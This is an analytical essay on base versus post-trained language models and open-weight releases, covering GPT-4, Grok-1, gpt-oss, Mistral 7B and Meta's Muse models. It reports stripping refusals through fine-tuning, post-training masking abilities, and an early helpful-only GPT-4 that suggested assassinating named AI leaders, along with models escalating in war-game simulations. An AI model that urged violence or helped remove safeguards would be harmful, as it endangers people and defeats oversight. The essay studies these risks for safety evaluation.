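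On 15 October Meta published a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of which it uses for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) mentions no base version. Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, the tuned model it had launched in August, and gave it additional safety post-training because open weights carry their own risks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), written by Meta engineers, says the extra training was meant to make the model harder to misuse when run without a larger system's guardrails.

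The licence for Muse Spark Open combines the two kinds of term. Riley (2026) reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* that developers can adapt the model or ship it inside their own software for free. A company that sells access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million in a year. Products must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and Meta forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses. For Llama 2, Meta had required a separate licence only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which affected a handful of its largest rivals. The new threshold applies to far smaller firms. Meta should have little trouble enforcing it, because hosting companies advertise the models they sell, but the military ban has the same weakness as before.

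| Release | Base version | Access | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, July 2022 | yes | open download | 13 forbidden uses, passed on with every copy |
| LLaMA, February 2023 | yes, with no tuned version | application, case by case | non-commercial research only |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | yes, beside a chat version | form and acceptance of the licence | acceptable-use policy, separate licence above 700 million users |
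| Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | none listed | open download | Apache 2.0, no forbidden uses |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | none announced | download, which Mixpeek describes as gated | $20 million hosting threshold, no military or critical-infrastructure use |

Meta has not explained why it did not release the base version, but there are two likely reasons. Anyone who had the base could skip the extra safety training. Releasing it would also help competitors, because Muse Spark Open shares its base with Muse Spark 1.3, a newer Meta model, according to PyTorch. Meta is keeping its strongest system, Muse Wonder, private too. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's AI unit, gave security and performance as reasons.

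Leaving out the base model makes Meta's safety claims harder to check. Meta says the results show strong safeguards and the model met Meta's own thresholds for release, but it published the weights before the full evaluation report. Sceptics could run the base and chat versions of Llama 2 side by side. The nearest comparison for Muse Spark Open is the August model, which Meta offers only through its own services, so outsiders can prompt it but cannot examine its weights.

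## GPT-4's base model and the case for testing before post-training

Like Muse Spark Open, GPT-4 came out only as a tuned model. OpenAI launched it on its own servers in March 2023 and never published the base model's weights. But it reported some test results for the base model and let a few outsiders use it. Those results bear on whether people who test only the finished assistant miss things they would have found by testing the base model.

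### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety, but it compares the base and tuned versions in a few places. The two did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam results came mainly from pretraining. The report's benchmark scores are for the base model. With five worked examples in the prompt, it correctly answered 86.4% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5.

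Post-training mattered more on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The before-and-after examples in the report do not show how the base model would have responded. In one, an "early" GPT-4 gave instructions for making a dangerous chemical, and the launch version refused. But in another, an early version refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, explaining that it was an AI model developed by OpenAI, so at least one of the early versions had already been through some post-training.

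OpenAI also disclosed that it had included part of the training set for GSM-8K, a test of school maths problems, in the pretraining data, and had accidentally included portions of another benchmark. Outsiders could not have discovered this themselves. GPT-NeoX-20B, by contrast, was trained on the Pile, which anyone could search for question-and-answer pages.

### Why test the base model as well?

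Some safety researchers objected when developers, including Google DeepMind, tested only post-trained models for dangerous abilities. They argued that post-training teaches a model to stop displaying an ability without necessarily removing it. If trainers rewarded a chess program for giving people a hard game and punished it whenever it won, it would learn to lose, and its rating would be far below its real ability. It would still need most of its chess knowledge to keep the games close. Testing the program before this training would reveal more of its strength, but might not reveal all of it, because the training could also have improved its chess while hiding the improvement.

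No developer trains a model this way, as people who make the argument admit. Developers want their models to be good at programming and following instructions, so they have no reason to hide those abilities. The comparison fits better where a developer rewards the model for not helping, as with requests about weapons or breaking into computers.

The argument also covers abilities that nobody thought to test for. *impressions from base gpt 4*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes a description by a user called janus of working with GPT-4's base model. The model tended to infer a good deal about an author from more than a couple of paragraphs of careful writing. It made systematic mistakes, such as assuming that the text came from LessWrong and dated from 2020 or 2021, and with less text it guessed that janus was a more typical member of the community. This ability is harder to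 notice in a chat assistant, which writes in its own voice and often declines to speculate about the user. It could matter for fraud, because someone might use it to connect a person with an anonymous account, but a tester working through a fixed list of tasks would probably not look for it.

This is suggestive, but it comes from one user. Janus generated four continuations at a time and chose among them. Readers could not judge the outputs because Janus was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share them. Janus also had a distinctive style and had published a lot, which would make Janus easier to recognize.

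Attitudes are harder to infer from a base model's output, because a single alarming passage shows only that such a passage was likely after that prompt. Janus reported, for instance, that GPT-4's base model sometimes produced ominous warnings about itself and that small flaws in a prompt could disrupt its output. Researchers need to run the model many times in the same situation to learn anything about its tendencies.

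In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4's base model and four tuned models under controlled conditions. In each simulation, one model made the decisions for eight countries over 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. Rivera and colleagues reported the base model's results separately because they expected it to be less precise and less safe than the models companies deploy. They also left the history of past actions out of its prompts because it had a shorter context window. They checked that changes to the prompt made no significant difference, but the comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

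### Calibration before and after post-training

The clearest thing OpenAI found in the base model and lost in post-training was calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every level of confidence $q$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = q) = q .$$

If a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 70% on each of 100 questions and gets about 70 right, it is well calibrated at that level. If it gives the same answers a probability of 95% each, it is just as accurate but overconfident by about 25 percentage points.

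OpenAI compared the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on part of MMLU with how often those options were right. The base model was "highly calibrated", but the post-trained model was significantly less so. OpenAI did not explain why, but the training objectives suggest a reason.

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that the evidence in the training text makes one of them right 70% of the time. The average pretraining loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model gives that answer a probability of exactly 70%. At 95% the loss rises to about 0.93, because the model does very badly whenever the other answer turns out to be right. Now suppose that post-training awards one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. A model that picks the likelier answer with probability $q$ earns on average

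$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q .$$

The average reward is 0.58 points for answering 70% and 0.70 for answering 100%, so the reward pushes the model towards certainty even though the evidence hasn't changed. Human ratings are less regular, but they don't reward honest probabilities either.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found the same pattern in models that anyone can download. The base version of Mistral-7B and a version with only supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, were better calibrated than a version also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Even base models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated when confidence was measured by how often their sampled answers agreed in meaning. The prediction of good calibration covers answers given without written-out reasoning, so it may not hold for the long solutions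 now expected from reasoning models.

Better calibration is useful, but it is not a hidden skill, since GPT-4's accuracy on the exams hardly changed. Unlike a disclaimer, calibrated probabilities can show which answers are most likely to be wrong. But readers see these probabilities only if whoever runs the model displays them, and a well-calibrated model is still wrong about three times in ten when it is 70% confident.

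### A hundred attempts at one problem

For stronger evidence that post-training can hide abilities, researchers have compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning to reach correct answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, measured this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p$,

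$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and about an 87% chance in 100. A test that allows only one attempt will usually miss the ability.

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average score and still reduce the number of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might have a 2% chance of solving each of the two problems on a test. After training, it might solve one of them 80% of the time and never solve the other.

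| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 40% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found curves that crossed in this way on every maths benchmark they tried, using Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion Llama model. The trained versions scored higher with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, the 32-billion base model led by about 9% at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt score rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while the score at 256 attempts fell. The researchers gave the base models no worked examples, which if anything put those models at a disadvantage.

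With enough attempts, a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. The base model had reached the right answer on 25 such problems in GSM8K, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On a harder competition test, five out of six did. The results for code were similar, and a program is less likely to succeed by luck because it has to pass a set of tests. However, the code comparisons started from instruction-tuned models, so they are weaker evidence about base models.

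Whether this shows post-training adds nothing new depends on what counts as new. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls it elicitation when post-training only makes behaviour the model could already produce more reliable, and creation when it widens what the model can reach. Yue and colleagues' reinforcement learning results are mostly elicitation by this definition. They found creation when a small model learned from a stronger model's written solutions, since the small model then beat its base model at every number of attempts.

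Later work complicates this picture. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens reasoning the base model already has, but notes that prolonged training can expand it. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) directly contradicts the conclusion of Yue and colleagues. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests there may be no single answer, because the effect depends on what the base model could already do, and proposes measuring this before post-training. Outsiders can do that only if they have access to the base model.

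A base model's inabilities may also be informative. *Physics of Language Models* reports that it is hard to teach a model a basic skill after pretraining, unless the extra training lasts about as long as pretraining did. If so, when a base model lacks a basic skill, a lightly tuned version will probably lack it too.

### Opening words that bring out reasoning

A hundred attempts may not be necessary. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) introduced a different way of drawing answers from an unchanged base model. On maths, programming and science tests, the model did about as well in a single attempt as a version trained with reinforcement learning. The method requires no training, only the probabilities the base model already produces.

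In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model write the rest. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the first token was a full stop followed by two line breaks and the second was "Okay". This raised its accuracy on 500 maths problems from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. Starting with "Alright" and a comma raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 72% to 87%, but did not help it with programming.

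The researchers found these openings without an answer key. They listed 20 openings that the base model was already likely to write, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems for every opening, and kept the one whose answers agreed with each other most. Reinforcement learning turned out to favor the same openings, increasing the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65. The base and trained models differed most at the first two tokens and were similar afterwards, much as Lin and colleagues had found in 2023 for chat models. On this evidence, a large part of the training had taught the model how to begin. (The opening also affected how readily the model refused harmful requests.)

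Wang and colleagues could investigate where the effect came from because the Allen Institute had published Olmo's data, checkpoints and training recipe. In a late stage of pretraining, the model had read many machine-written reasoning examples, 83% of which began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues changed "okay" to "chicken" throughout these examples and trained the model on them again. Answers that opened with "Chicken" were correct 2.4% of the time after training on the original data and 37.2% of the time after training on the edited data. Base model results therefore need careful interpretation, because some of the reasoning that Wang and colleagues drew out came from material the developers had added on purpose, although the "Okay" opening already helped before that stage.

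### GPT-4's base model as an agent

The strongest evidence against testing base models comes from GPT-4's base model. In March 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a study of how much post-training improves agents. Agents are programs that let a model take one action after another, such as running a command on a computer. The study used 195 tasks, including repairing a server, writing a small website and looking up answers online. An agent built on the base model succeeded at 5% of them, give or take 2 points, even though METR had put an example of agent behaviour in its prompt. An agent built on the tuned version of June 2023 succeeded at 30%, give or take 6 points. The gap was about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as agents. METR then gave the tuned model better tools and had it choose among several possible actions at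 each step, which raised its score to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

A test of the base model alone would therefore have made GPT-4 look almost useless as an agent, probably partly because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 20-step task about 82% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of the time. Post-training makes each step more reliable, so even if it teaches no new skill, it can turn an agent that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds.

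METR noted limits to its results. It had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model and thought more work would probably improve the results. For some kinds of task, it had kept only those where an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, a tuned model, had some success, which probably favored tuned models. The tasks were also not designed to test for dangerous abilities.

The 5% is also an average, so it is a poor guide to what many attempts would achieve. If the base model had a 5% chance at every task, 50 independent attempts at each would solve about 92% of them. If it always solved one task in 20 and could never solve the rest, 50 attempts would still solve only 5%. METR ran each task at most three times, which is too few to distinguish between these cases. Its figures do show that someone would get very little from the model without much effort.

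Critics of base-model testing therefore recommend a "helpful-only" model, which is post-trained to do tasks as well as possible but not trained to refuse. They expect dangerous skills to show up sooner in such a model than in a base model, and METR's results support this. So does the experience of Nathan Labenz, an early GPT-4 tester whose account is quoted in the LessWrong discussion. OpenAI had trained the version he used to be purely helpful. When he posed as an activist who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. He got this answer without having to search for the right opening words or try a hundred times.

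This seems the better test for abilities that evaluators already worry about, such as hacking. Its weakness is that its results depend on what evaluators choose to train the model to do. Testing the base model is still useful for finding abilities nobody has thought of, getting a better measure of confidence, and providing a baseline for judging what post-training changed.

### What base weights show, and to whom

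Publishing a base model reveals some abilities easily, others only to people with the right resources, and some not at all.

| Ability | What the base model shows | Who is likely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and exam questions | most of it, with a few worked examples | anyone who can run or rent the model |
| Judging its own confidence | often more than the tuned version | people with access to token probabilities |
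| Maths and programming problems | much of it, after many attempts or with a good opening | people with computing power and some way to pick out correct answers |
| Inferring who wrote a text | possibly more than a chat version, on anecdotal evidence | patient users who write long prompts |
| Long tasks with tools | little | people who can fine-tune the model |
| Skills learned from a stronger model | nothing, because the base does not have them yet | nobody, until someone trains it further |

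The need to pick out correct answers limits misuse as well as research. A programmer with tests can generate a hundred programs and keep the one that works. Someone who wants to make a dangerous chemical gets a hundred recipes and no easy way to tell which is right, so a 2% chance of a correct answer is much less useful to them. Picking the most common answer helps with maths problems, but a model can also repeat the same mistake many times. Fine-tuning removes some of this protection by making correct answers more common, and people with money and technical skill are the most likely to do it.

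Casual users may see a base model ramble and conclude that it is weak. A notice could correct this by explaining that the untuned model's scores underestimate what it could do after others develop it further. The usual warnings about false or offensive text describe the model's default behavior, so a policymaker can learn little from them about what it could do after a week of work.

Examining a model's weights can also reveal things that prompting would not. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen1.5 models of three sizes different training histories and then the same safety training, so that they behaved equally safely. They found that hazardous concepts were generally more accessible in the internal layers of models that had earlier trained on harmful material. This comparison required the weights of tuned models and a known training history, which few developers publish.

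### Publishing or private access

Instead of publishing GPT-4, OpenAI let selected people test it privately. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as cybersecurity and biological risk, tried to make it misbehave, and OpenAI used their findings to improve its refusals. Unlike publishing, private testing lets the developer learn about problems while it can still fix them or decide against a launch.

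*Early access for safety testing* describes a wider programme that OpenAI later opened for safety researchers to test its next frontier models. OpenAI's *early access terms* limit participants to safety research and forbid them to train a model on the outputs. OpenAI may review their prompts and may withdraw features without notice. These are reasonable precautions against misuse, but they make researchers dependent on the company they are examining. According to a commenter's summary in the LessWrong discussion, OpenAI removed Labenz from its testing programme after he took his concerns to a member of its board. That is one side of the story, but if he had been testing a downloaded model, OpenAI could not have taken it away.

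Testers with private access often can't use the methods that reveal the most about a model. METR could fine-tune OpenAI's models only through OpenAI's own service, and acknowledged that full access to the weights might have produced substantially stronger results. In the LessWrong discussion, gwern similarly argues that failing to bring out an ability through such a service is very weak evidence that the model lacks it, because the service adjusts the model only lightly. The "chicken" experiment also needed the training data and an earlier checkpoint, so it would have been impossible on GPT-4 even with full access to the final weights.

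The disagreement was still unresolved in July 2026, when OpenAI offered free ChatGPT access to 100,000 academics. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) noted that the offer did not address a central request from researchers who study AI itself, who want weights and the data behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic say that withholding weights helps prevent misuse. That argument is strongest for the most capable models, because fine-tuning could quickly turn a base model into a dangerous agent. It is much weaker for models of Olmo's size, and most research on what post-training hides has used models that small.

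Results from private access are also harder for others to check. Rivera and colleagues published their code and simulation data, so anyone can repeat their war games with the Llama 2 chat model they downloaded. To repeat them with GPT-4's base model, a researcher needs OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI must still be running the model.

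## Grok-1 and gpt-oss, publishing only the raw model or only the tuned one

In March 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly released the base model of a chatbot it was selling. OpenAI had let only selected testers use such a model. According to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024), Grok-1 had 314 billion parameters, and the weights were the raw checkpoint from the end of pretraining in October 2023. xAI kept the tuned version private. In August 2025 OpenAI did the opposite with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, publishing two tuned models without their base models.

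### The notices on Grok-1 and Mistral 7B

xAI's only caution in the announcement was that Grok-1 was not fine-tuned "for any specific application, such as dialogue". Developers could learn from this which stage of training was missing. xAI did not add that the model might write false or abusive text, which a newcomer might not expect from something with almost the same name as the chatbot. xAI also had little need of a notice to protect itself, because the Apache 2.0 licence disclaims warranties and liability in its standard text.

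Mistral AI, a French start-up, had published a base model under the same licence six months earlier. *Mistral 7B* (2023) offered the 7.3-billion-parameter model for use "without restrictions", along with a chat version fine-tuned as a demonstration. Paul Röttger, an AI safety researcher, then posted examples of its answers to a list of 178 questions. Some discussed the benefits of ethnic cleansing or gave instructions for violent crimes. 404 Media's *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot That Gives Detailed Instructions* reports that Mistral only then added to its announcement that the chat version had no moderation mechanism.

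The base model's card has a similar notice. Mistral AI explains in its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.1* that the model is "a pretrained base model and therefore does not have any moderation mechanisms". That reason is correct for the base model but cannot explain why the chat version lacked moderation, since Mistral had fine-tuned that version on public instruction datasets without adding guardrails. The chat version was more likely to surprise people because it answered questions as an assistant would. 404 Media got refusals to some violent requests and instructions in reply to others, which suggests that the reporters were using the chat version and that some of the public data contained refusals.

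Röttger mainly objected to Mistral's silence about safety. He told 404 Media that if Mistral had wanted to share an unmoderated model, it should have said so explicitly from the start. This seems fair, since one sentence would have been enough. The delay also mattered because Mistral had released the model as a torrent, and people who had already downloaded it had no reason to reread the announcement.

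### What Grok-1 revealed about Grok

Subscribers to X Premium+, a paid plan on Musk's social network, could use the Grok chatbot. Data Phoenix's *xAI is releasing the base model weights and network architecture of Grok-1* pointed out that the chatbot used a different model from the one xAI had released, which had no fine-tuning or instruction tuning. The release let outsiders see the size and design of the underlying network. Grok-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that parts of the network are divided into "experts" and only some of them, in this case two out of eight, process each token.

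xAI described Grok-1's training data only as a large amount of text, as Willison noted in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*. It did not publish the tuning data or the tuned weights, so outsiders could not examine how xAI had given the chatbot its personality or what it had trained the chatbot to refuse. A subscriber with the right hardware could give the same prompt to the released model and the chatbot. But the checkpoint was five months old when xAI released it, so a difference between the answers could have come from the tuning or from anything else xAI had changed since.

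Engineers at the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, tested the weights soon after the release. *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024) compares Grok-1 with other open models on three MMLU subjects, with five worked examples in each prompt. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | High school maths | College maths | Global facts |
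|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 175 billion | 24.4% | 33% | not tested |
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 27.0% | 25% | not tested |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 35.6% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixtral | 47 billion | 38.5% | 46% | 51% |
| Grok-1 | 314 billion | 39.6% | 41% | 44% |

Asif and colleagues called the results underwhelming for a model that needs so much hardware. Mixtral, a later Mistral model with less than a sixth of Grok-1's parameters, did better on two of the three subjects. But three subjects out of 57 are a weak basis for a ranking, and Grok-1 beat Llama 2 on the 100-question college maths test by only one answer.

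They also used an automated scorer to measure toxicity on prompts chosen to provoke it. Grok-1 averaged 0.355, compared with 0.378 for Mixtral, 0.255 for GPT-3.5 and 0.222 for GPT-4. Asif and colleagues suggested that Grok-1's score might be intentional, because xAI had advertised Grok as having "a rebellious streak". This is doubtful, as they partly acknowledged, because the raw model had not had the later training that normally reduces toxicity. Any rebellious streak probably came from tuning too. This mistake is easy to make when a company publishes a base model and sells a chatbot under nearly the same name.

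Very few subscribers could have checked any of this themselves. Grok-1 came as a 318 GB torrent, and Willison estimated that it would need about 320 GB of graphics memory. Asif and colleagues said it needed eight Nvidia A100 processors with 80 GB each, or 640 GB in all, even though xAI had already compressed the weights. xAI's code was also slow, because the company had written it to be correct and had not optimised it. The Vector engineers had the hardware but tested only three subjects because the model took so long to answer.

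### What it costs to finish a base model

Anyone who wanted a chatbot from Grok-1 had to do the post-training themselves. In 2022 this looked like a small job compared with pretraining, since OpenAI's post-training of InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3. Mistral AI used a simpler process still for the chat version of its 7.3-billion-parameter model, with only public data and "no tricks", and reported that the result was comparable to chat models with 13 billion parameters on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

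A small percentage helps an outsider less when the model is as large as Grok-1. At 16 bits per parameter, a common precision for fine-tuning, the weights alone take up 628 GB, and training needs more memory on top of that. The outsider also needs good sample answers and, for reinforcement learning, some way to judge outputs. OpenAI got these from contractors for InstructGPT. xAI had presumably done similar work for its own chatbot but shared none of it, so each group that wanted a usable Grok-1 had to repeat it.

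Post-training's share of training compute has grown since 2025, when reasoning models became common. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes post-training as a supervised stage followed by a "high-compute RL stage" (reinforcement learning), but the amount of compute used in that stage is not public. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, without dividing this between pretraining and post-training.

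The split between pretraining and post-training compute makes a large difference to anyone starting from a base model. If post-training had taken the same share as InstructGPT's, it would have needed about 37,000 processor-hours, or roughly $75,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. If it had taken a third of the total, it would have needed 700,000 hours and $1.4 million. A university group might be able to afford the first amount but not the second. So a company that publishes only a raw checkpoint today probably leaves outsiders with much more work than xAI did in 2024, and the untuned model is a worse guide to what the finished product can do.

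### Requests for the missing base models

In 2024, Microsoft had already released Phi-3, a family of small language models, in instruction-tuned versions only. On Hugging Face, the user rombodawg complained in a discussion titled *Why no base models?* that training on top of instruction-tuned models gave poor results, and threatened to use Llama 3 instead. Microsoft replied that it was "not ready to release the base model" and closed the discussion.

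A second request, *Any plans to release pre-trained (base) models?*, gave better reasons. Defetya wanted to adapt Phi-3 to another language, which usually takes continued pretraining. A comment in the same discussion added that the base would help people understand whether Phi-3's gains came from instruction tuning or from a better pretrained model. Switching to Llama 3 would solve the language problem, but only Phi-3's own base could show what Microsoft had achieved before tuning.

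In spring 2025 OpenAI announced that it would publish an open-weight model and asked developers what they wanted. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to release open-weight reasoning LLM without usage restrictions*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to avoid anything "silly" like Meta's 700-million-user threshold, and the company planned to meet developers in several regions. On 5 August it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and fits on one 80 GB processor, and the smaller needs only 16 GB of memory, so far more people could run them than Grok-1.

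Nathan Lambert, who works on the Allen Institute's Olmo models, wrote in Interconnects' *gpt-oss* that everyone following the field would have expected OpenAI to withhold the base models, but that this "matters substantially for researchers". He thought OpenAI should publish them to earn researchers' goodwill, though he said they would not have been ideal for research because they are large mixture-of-experts models. He thought the best models for researchers are base models with 1 to 7 billion parameters that don't use a mixture of experts, and he expected researchers to keep using those from Qwen, a Chinese model family.

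Hannaneh Hajishirzi, also of the Allen Institute, asked for more, telling TechTarget's *Belatedly, OpenAI releases two new open weight models* that OpenAI should release its data, its full recipe, and what had and had not worked at each stage of training. She understood why it might refuse, since "almost all the secrets are always in the details". Both critics were asking OpenAI to publish the kind of material that the Allen Institute already publishes for its own models.

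OpenAI's announcement did not explain why it left out the base models. Its *Open models* page invites feature requests, which may guide future releases, but says OpenAI won't reply to them directly. In *base model*, ehartford asked the Chinese company MiniMax for the base weights of one of its models. MiniMax politely replied that it had no such plan at the moment and closed the discussion without giving a reason. These companies may have good reasons, but unless they share them, outsiders can't tell whether they withheld the base models for safety or commercial reasons.

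OpenAI gave better warnings than xAI had. It reported in the model card that, without web access, gpt-oss-120b wrongly answered 78% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA and gpt-oss-20b 91%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a tuned model that it sells, was wrong on 75%. A reader can act on these figures, for example by connecting the model to a search tool. OpenAI also told developers to filter the models' written reasoning before showing it to users. It had avoided training the reasoning to look acceptable so that researchers could monitor it for misbehaviour, and it warned that the reasoning could therefore contain invented or harmful content.

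### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers usually test how often the released model refuses harmful requests, although determined attackers will modify the model. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialised data and at least a million dollars of computing time, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attack by further training a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b with OpenAI's own methods.

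OpenAI researchers made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused. They also trained two specialized versions, one in biology with web browsing and one in hacking. The biology version also received the training against refusals. The researchers tested whether either specialized version would reach "High" capability under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help that allows them to create known biological threats. They also compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model below that level, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

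| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | about equal to Kimi K2 | one point higher |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | slightly above DeepSeek R1 | lower |
| Long questions about making biological threats | no clear difference | lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | higher | lower |
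| Professional hacking challenges | not compared | lower |

The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused, but it was still worse than expert scientists at finding errors in procedures. In the model card, however, OpenAI reports that o3 also did best on the multiple-choice test. The two documents cover slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the difference, and a one-point gap is within the noise of such tests.

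Extra training barely helped with hacking. Without hints, no model completed any of five simulated attacks on a network. Most failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That may be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but anyone attacking a live system would risk being noticed long before making that many attempts.

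Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They may also have underestimated how far a real attacker could get, since they used a fairly small training dataset and basic tools. METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method for OpenAI and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked urgent. It declined one of the urgent recommendations, to use stronger tools in every test, because it expected little further gain.

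This was a better basis for a decision than OpenAI had for GPT-2, when it never said what result would have kept the model private. But the conclusion goes out of date quickly. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it was already treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

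### Does withholding the base reduce the risk?

The worst-case test began with a tuned model, so it did not measure what an attacker could do with gpt-oss's base. The question is how much marginal risk a release adds, meaning misuse risk beyond that from existing technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a framework for assessing marginal risk, but found that the research of the time was insufficient to do so for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure. People can still disagree about how large that risk is, especially if they choose different baselines.

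For a base model, the baseline should include the tuned version if it is already public. Let $H(S)$ be the harm people could do with a set of models $S$. If $E$ is the set of existing models, $t$ the tuned version and $b$ the base, the marginal risk of publishing the base as well is

$$H(E \cup \{t, b\}) - H(E \cup \{t\}).$$

xAI published no tuned version, so the marginal risk of Grok-1 was $H(E \cup \{b\}) - H(E)$. This was probably close to zero. Llama 2 and Mixtral were already public, did about as well on the few tests available, and ran on much cheaper machines. An abuser with the hardware and skill to finish Grok-1 had easier options.

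For gpt-oss the tuned model is the greater concern, because it has had the training that makes a model useful for long tasks. GPT-4's base model was almost useless as an agent. Withholding the base model also does not stop attackers from getting around the tuned model's refusals, because people can remove the safeguards from open weights and partly recover base-like behaviour, as VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025) reported within two weeks of the release.

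A partial recovery of the base model is much less useful for research than for misuse. An attacker only needs the model to comply, but a researcher studying what pretraining produced has to be sure that the behaviour comes from pretraining, and they can't be sure of that with an approximation. Withholding the base therefore hinders researchers more than attackers, at least when the tuned version is public.

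The best argument for withholding the base model is that it would matter a great deal if developers invented post-training safeguards that survive fine-tuning, because a published base would give attackers a copy that never had them. For now, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this difficult. Withholding the base makes it slightly more difficult.

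Companies may also withhold a base model for reasons unrelated to misuse. Releasing one saves competitors the most expensive part of development. Interconnects also cites legal risk, since American companies face copyright lawsuits and cannot take back a published model. A base model might increase that risk because it is trained only to continue text, which makes it more likely to continue a copyrighted passage.

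### Filtering the data before training

People who accept that post-training safeguards are weak often argue that developers should filter the pretraining data instead. If a model was never trained on text explaining how to do something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it. That protection covers both the base model and the tuned model, so a developer could publish both.

The best-known support for this comes from O'Brien and colleagues' 2025 experiments, which filtered material on biological threats out of the training data. Casper and colleagues, some of whom also worked on those experiments, report that the filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model and greatly reduced its knowledge of the subject. The filter also removed many harmless documents, because its designers gave up some precision to keep the computation low.

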